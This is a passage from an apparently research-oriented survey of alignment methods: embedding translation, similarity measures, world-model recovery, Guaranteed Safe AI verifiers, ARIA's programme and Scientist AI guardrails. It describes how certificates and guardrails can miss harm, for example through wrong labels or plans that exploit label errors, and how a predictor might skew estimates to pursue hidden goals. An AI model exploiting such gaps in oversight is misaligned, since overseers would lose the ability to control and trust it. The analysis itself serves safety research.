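The first goal alone is not enough, because a program could produce a realistic set of vectors but assign them to the wrong texts. In one test, removing either the third or the fourth goal reduced accuracy to zero.

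Jha and colleagues measured accuracy as how often a translated vector was closer to the right target vector than to any other, usually in batches of 8,192. They also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The models in the table are GTR, Granite, E5 and GTE, which encode text, and CLIP, which was trained on both images and text.

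| Translation | Test texts | Average cosine similarity | Right vector closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to Granite | questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.81 | 99% |
| GTR to E5 | questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.83 | 84% |
| GTR to E5 | medical records | 0.82 | 1% |
| GTE to CLIP | questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.62 | 0% |

The first row is impressive because GTR and Granite are built on different base networks and their untranslated vectors match no better than chance. Vec2vec had no paired examples to learn from, so it must have relied on structure the two models share. Some other successes are less informative. GTE and E5, for example, share a base network, and their vectors already matched without translation.

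vec2vec trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, so the medical records are a case of distribution shift. Accuracy from GTR to E5 fell from 84% to 1%, while cosine similarity fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. On the original texts, a simpler matching method also averaged 0.83 for this pair and found almost no correct matches. The likely reason is that E5's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so even the wrong one looks similar. Some other pairs coped much better with the medical records, and GTE to Stella, which share a base network, still had an accuracy of 100%.

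The method also needs a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from the source model but only 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable too, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear maps for the same kind of alignment, and Lang and Forré's method also requires a linear translation.

### A high score that misses the feature that matters

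Two networks can be similar on average and still disagree about the one feature that a reward depends on. Suppose two networks describe each guest at the beer-and-juice party by 100 features, each +1 or −1. They agree on the first 99. The last feature is age, which network A records as +1 for adults and −1 for minors, while network B records +1 for everyone. As before, 30% of guests are minors.

The two vectors for an adult are identical. For a minor, they differ in one entry out of 100, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.98. The average over all guests is

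0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.994.

If the features are independent and the first 99 are evenly split between +1 and −1, CKA over many guests would be about 0.996. By either measure, the networks are almost the same. But if the other features give no clue to age, a robot that relies on network B does no better than the one that could not see age, and earns at most 0.7 instead of 1.0.

Networks can also score low even when they share the concept that matters. If the networks agree about age and their other 99 features are unrelated, the average cosine similarity is only about 0.01, but a robot using either network could still serve every guest correctly. Similarity scores between vision and language models, whether high or low, therefore don't show whether an agent has an overseer's concept.

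It would be more useful to test the feature directly by checking whether the agent's representation separates guests who differ in age but are otherwise alike. This still might not settle what the feature means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on correlations cannot solve the "disjunction problem", a long-standing puzzle about what determines the content of a representation. For example, if the test includes no very short adults, a feature that picks out every minor might stand for "minor" or for "minor or very short adult", much as the rewards in CoinRun fitted two goals.

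### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Capable agents might also share some structure because they have to succeed in the same world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent's choices can reveal how its environment works, even to someone who cannot inspect the agent's internals.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. The quantity to recover is P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. The agent must be able to pursue any goal made of up to n steps, with a success rate of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An analyst can then estimate P with an error of at most

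√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. The analyst gives it a goal it can meet either by stepping left and then having at most k of its next ten pushes succeed, or by stepping right and then having more than k succeed. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An ideal robot therefore steps right when k is 6 and left when k is 7, and from this the analyst can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time.

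More steps give a better estimate. If n is 1,000 and the agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate, the error for this door is at most 0.03. But the estimate can miss rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error is about 0.0014 even if the agent is perfect, so the estimate could be zero. And if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

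In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

The analyst chooses the states, writes the goals in terms of them, and gets back the probabilities of moving between them, so the recovered model is expressed in the analyst's variables. Richens and colleagues say they aim to recover the true dynamics of the environment, not the subjective model the agent uses to choose its actions. One agent might represent the door as a solid object and another as a field, yet both could make the same choices, and the analyst would recover the same 70% from each. The theorem therefore shows that an agent's behaviour contains information about the world, but it doesn't identify the agent's concepts or translate them into the overseer's.

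This limits the theorem's use in the SmartVault. The owner could include "the diamond is in the vault" as a state and set goals about it, but the theorem assumes that the agent is good at achieving those goals as the owner means them. If the agent took the phrase to mean "the camera shows a diamond", its choices would reveal the probabilities for the camera image. The owner would need some other way to tell which probabilities the choices revealed.

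The choice of variables matters even more when the agent cannot see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents and to agents that act partly at random. The result seems to imply that an agent must know the underlying world even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes attributes this to the goals, which refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

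In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) uses tests of that second kind to ask what an agent must remember to predict its own future observations. Success generally does not reveal the hidden dynamics, but it does require the agent to keep some distinctions in memory. Consider an agent that bets on whether an event will happen and falls 5% short of the best possible success rate. If the event has a probability of 0.9, the agent can bet on the less likely outcome at most 5.6% of the time. If the probability is 0.55, it can do so up to 27.5% of the time, because each wrong bet lowers its chance of success by less. An agent can therefore perform well while getting more of the close calls wrong.

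Nayebi also proves that two agents must separate situations in the same way wherever the difference matters to their decisions, provided that both come close to perfect performance on the same tests and keep no unnecessary distinctions. They may still encode those distinctions differently. Two robots that reliably serve the right drinks at the beer-and-juice party must both separate adults from minors. If both had trained only at parties where every guest was an adult, the theorem would not imply that either represents age.

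## Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI: stating goals inside a separate world model

Even if nobody knows whether an agent represents age, a designer can put age into a separate model and let the agent act only when that model predicts an acceptable result. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that work this way. Each has a world model, which predicts the effects of the agent's actions, and a safety specification, which states in the model's terms which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves or estimates a limit on the chance that the agent will violate the specification. The paper ranks versions of each part by how much safety they would provide, from weak to very ambitious:

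| Part | Weak | Stronger | Very ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | models with a proof that they simplify physics correctly |
| Safety specification | a rule in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | a logical formula that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts | a complete account of everything people might want |
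| Verifier | a standard set of tests | a proven limit on the chance of failure | the same, with a proof short enough for a person to check |

In the formal definition, a world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the designers may not trust any single distribution. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a model m, and the verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m). The system passes if the result is in a permitted range. This calculation does not include the real world or the intentions of the people who wrote ψ.

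A specification can use temporal logic, as restraining bolts do, but it can also refer to probabilities and to what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues require that an agent be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that the agent has nothing more to gain beyond some point.

### From a proposed action to a certificate

Suppose the party robot proposes to put a bowl of punch on a table where children are sitting, and the specification limits the chance of a minor getting alcohol to 0.001. The world model receives the guest list, the seating and a record of which bottles went into the bowl. It gives a probability of 0.002 that someone used the wrong bottle and a probability of 0.5 that, if so, a child would drink the punch before an adult noticed. The verifier multiplies these to get 0.001, which is within the limit, and issues a certificate that others can check.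 The robot waits for this certificate before carrying the bowl to the table. If the result had exceeded the limit, a simpler backup program would have kept the bowl in the kitchen.

This doesn't use the robot's own features s, so nobody has to translate them into the overseer's features l. However, the model has to match the world, and it won't if a guest slips vodka into the bowl and the model doesn't include that event. The model's labels also have to match what people meant. Suppose the label "alcohol" covers only what someone poured into the bowl, but the host would also object to fruit soaked in rum. A child could then eat the fruit, and the outcome would still count as safe in the model.

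### What the certificate covers

Suppose the verifier has proved that, in the model, the label "safe" is true with a probability of at least 0.999. The model's predictions differ from the world by up to 0.02 in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the world, the label is therefore true with a probability of at least 0.979. Suppose also that in 5% of all cases the label reads "safe" although a child has had something the host meant to forbid. The probability of an outcome that is safe in the host's sense is then at least

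1 − 0.001 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.929.

The certificate covers only a failure rate of 0.001, but the total failure rate could be as high as 0.071, which is 71 times that. A perfect proof would raise the guaranteed success rate only from 0.929 to 0.93, while halving the label error would raise it to 0.954. These figures don't justify a guarantee above 0.929, because the three kinds of failure could all happen on different evenings.

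Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler bound that covers model error over time but not label error. If the probability that a model goes wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe should stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.905 for 100 steps and 0.368 for 1,000. They therefore suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it must be recertified or shut down safely.

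Designers can make the certificate account for some model error. In the punch example, they could have the model return every distribution within 0.02 of its best guess. The verifier would then certify a violation probability of at most 0.021. This bound better reflects the model's uncertainty but exceeds the limit of 0.001, so the bowl would stay in the kitchen. Label error is harder to include because this model has no variable for what the host meant.

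The 5% must also hold for the actions the agent actually proposes. Suppose the robot can choose among 1,000 plans and the labels wrongly pass ten of them, an error rate of 1% for a plan chosen at random. If those ten are the fastest, a robot that searches for the fastest certified plan will choose one of them every time. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the agent plans well.

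### Can a model of an open world be accurate enough?

One objection to this approach is that the world outside a laboratory may be too complicated to model well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model should give a weak guarantee instead of a false one. For people, whose behaviour is especially hard to predict, they suggest listing everything each person might do, without probabilities, and having the verifier check every case. If the list for the party includes "a guest spikes the punch", the bowl fails the check, however unlikely this is. This protects against any behaviour on the list, but a long list leaves the robot very little it is allowed to do.

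Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if accurate prediction were possible, and that in that case a good enough world model must be possible too. But an accurate model may not be enough. The SmartVault's predictor was accurate, and its owner still could not use it to find out where the diamond was. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a highly accurate model of human behaviour could be interpretable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

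Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets outsiders examine them. A regulator could ask why the punch model leaves out tampering, but it would be much harder to ask such a question about a neural network that had only passed its tests.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a related worry, that people may be unable to predict the actions of systems more intelligent than themselves. A verifier partly avoids this problem because it can check each proposed action without predicting which actions the agent will propose. It must still predict each action's effects, which may be just as hard if the agent proposes a molecule or a long program that no person understands.

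### Can anyone specify harm?

As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues define harm in terms of causes. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility that represents what is normal. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and an alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the utility is 0.2 if the robot gives a child beer, 0.8 if it gives the child juice, and 0.5 if it ignores the child. If the default utility is 0.6, giving beer and ignoring the child both count as harm, but ignoring the child would not if the default were 0.4. The definition is precise, but someone still has to set the default by deciding how well a party guest should normally fare.

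Narrower specifications are one way around this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in permitted places. Designers can also write a specification for a whole system when they cannot write one for its parts. For example, they can require a car to avoid collisions without defining exactly which images contain a pedestrian. This specification is easier to write, but the world model then has to predict how often the car's vision system will fail to detect a pedestrian.

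Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal goal, which is true but doesn't make the goal easier to write. They are more persuasive when they suggest that AI systems could look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. ACE did something similar with the two possible goals in CoinRun, and one answer from a person was then enough to improve the agent.

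### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded related work since mid-2024 under the name Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful systems should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". Ammann, the programme's director, judged in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for modelling and proof, because it expected many of the capabilities it needed to arrive soon without a dedicated team (ARIA, 2025).

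The programme's first target is cybersecurity, where the correspondence problem is relatively easy. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and avoid certain kinds of vulnerability. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which is a clear case of model error.

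ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. Ammann's plan reports no results from the programme's own applications. The plan's main precedent is HACMS, an earlier project by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Formally verified components from that project, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of which was a crewed helicopter.

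As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The punch example supports this, since model and label error account for 0.07 of the possible failure rate of 0.071. The programme also plans to check observations against the model while a system runs. These checks might detect a guest pouring something into the bowl, but they probably wouldn't reveal that the label "alcohol" leaves out soaked fruit, because the model already predicts that children will eat fruit. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

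### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, wants an AI system to infer the world model itself. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories about what causes what. The other part, called the inference machine, estimates probabilities by averaging over the theories:

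P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and if it is short. Each extra bit in its description halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

Suppose the theory that guests will leave the punch alone has a weight of 0.9 and implies a 0.001 chance of harm. A rival theory, that someone at the party likes to spike drinks, has a weight of 0.1 and implies a 0.3 chance. The weighted average is 0.0309, which exceeds the limit, so the system rejects the bowl. A system that used only the likelier theory would have approved it. Averaging therefore lets the estimate account for some model error, but only across theories the system has found, and the paper acknowledges that no search is guaranteed to find every good one.

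Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only outputs are probabilities, and it has no goals or memory that last from one question to the next. A user could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. They therefore propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check questions and answers for danger. They also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems.

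The guardrail considers several plausible interpretations of a safety rule. For the soaked fruit, it might give a weight of 0.8 to "no alcoholic drinks for minors" and 0.2 to "no alcohol of any kind for minors". If a child is certain to eat the fruit, the chance of breaking the rule is 0.2, far above the limit. Considering several interpretations adds a variable for the host's meaning, which the punch model lacked. This can reduce label error if one of the interpretations is correct and gets enough weight, but the weights have to come from evidence about what hosts mean.

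### Tying "harm" to a variable

Most such evidence consists of things people have said, which may be false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the training data so that "the punch has no alcohol" becomes "a guest said that the punch has no alcohol". Whether the punch has no alcohol is then a latent variable, which the system must consider as a possible cause of the guest's remark. Only measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running programs enter the data directly as facts. An overseer asks a question in the factual form to learn what the system expects to happen, rather than what somebody would say about it.

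Suppose the punch is equally likely to contain alcohol or not. If it has none, a guest says so with probability 0.9. If it has some, a guest still says it has none with probability 0.2. After two guests independently say it has none, the probability that they are right is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.04), or about 0.95. If the second guest only repeated the first, the probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. A system that models why people say things can tell these cases apart, whereas one that learned only to imitate guests would have no need to.

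Naming a variable "the punch has no alcohol" doesn't guarantee that it has that meaning. It might instead track what careful guests would say about the punch. Bengio and colleagues expect the variable to take on the intended meaning because a single fact can explain many people's remarks more briefly than a separate account of each speaker. They also expect the structure of language to help the distinction between facts and claims generalize to subjects with few direct measurements. They describe both as premises that need testing.

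These premises are plausible for alcohol, which a laboratory can measure. They are less plausible for harm, because many records of harm are people's judgements. A variable that meant "most people would call this harmful" might explain those records as well as one that meant "this is harmful". The system would then resemble the SmartVault's human simulator, which correct labels alone could not rule out.

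Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to statements that are definitely true or false. A guardrail therefore needs a list of outcomes its designers have marked as harmful, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes. "A child drinks beer" can go on the list, but people may not agree on whether a thirsty child has been harmed. The designers have to settle such cases themselves, as they do when they write a safety specification.

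In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer states the reasons for a prediction in ordinary sentences, as a partial remedy for hidden knowledge. The system estimates the probability of each sentence and uses these estimates in its answer, so a persuasive explanation that does not support the conclusion should increase the training error. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the system may also have knowledge it cannot put into words, so the Explainer does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

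A guardrail also has to predict what an action would cause, which is harder than predicting what usually happens next. Kim points out that a model trained only on passive observations can learn which events go together without learning what a different action would change. Suppose hosts leave punch unattended only when they trust their guests. The records will contain few problems with unattended punch, but it still may not be safe for a robot to leave a bowl unattended at every party. Scientist AI would need experiments or correct assumptions about causes to separate the effect of leaving the punch unattended from the effect of having trustworthy guests.

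### The guardrail's threshold

LawZero gives a made-up example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that giving the 55% figure would lead to harm, compares this with the risk of giving no answer, and withholds its answer.

In the 2026 paper, this comparison uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. If the risk without the answer were 1%, the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. An answer that raised the risk from one in a million to one in 10,000 would raise the log-odds by about 4.6. A threshold of 4 would block the second answer but allow the first, which is far more dangerous. Designers could avoid this by also limiting the total probability of harm.

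### The argument against hidden goals

A predictor could give false estimates to influence events. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to be right. Scientist AI's training would never reward it for the effects of its answers, only for how well it explains a fixed set of data.

Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes a dangerous predictor unlikely, because serious harm would require many coordinated false estimates. They group possible predictors by training error and prove, under stated conditions, that

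P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue separately that R and C are small, which the theorem does not show. Their argument about C seems more doubtful. Training might favour dangerous predictors by accident if whatever makes a network easy to train also tends to make it strategic. They call this "accidental correlation" and expect it to be limited because nothing in training rewards harmful effects.

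The paper also measures danger by what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the training data. If the data leave out a hazard, the harm can happen even when the bound holds. Like the certificate for the punch, the bound doesn't cover model error. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor.

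LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, has begun work on the system. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate its main components. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models. The 2025 paper suggested building an early version by fine-tuning an ordinary language model. A guardrail built this way would start from a network trained to imitate human text, so the 2026 safety argument would not apply to it.

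LawZero's list of publications includes one related set of experiments, in which researchers disturbed the activations of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could easily identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. The list includes no results from a trained Scientist AI, so it doesn't show how often the guardrail would miss a harmful action or block a harmless one.
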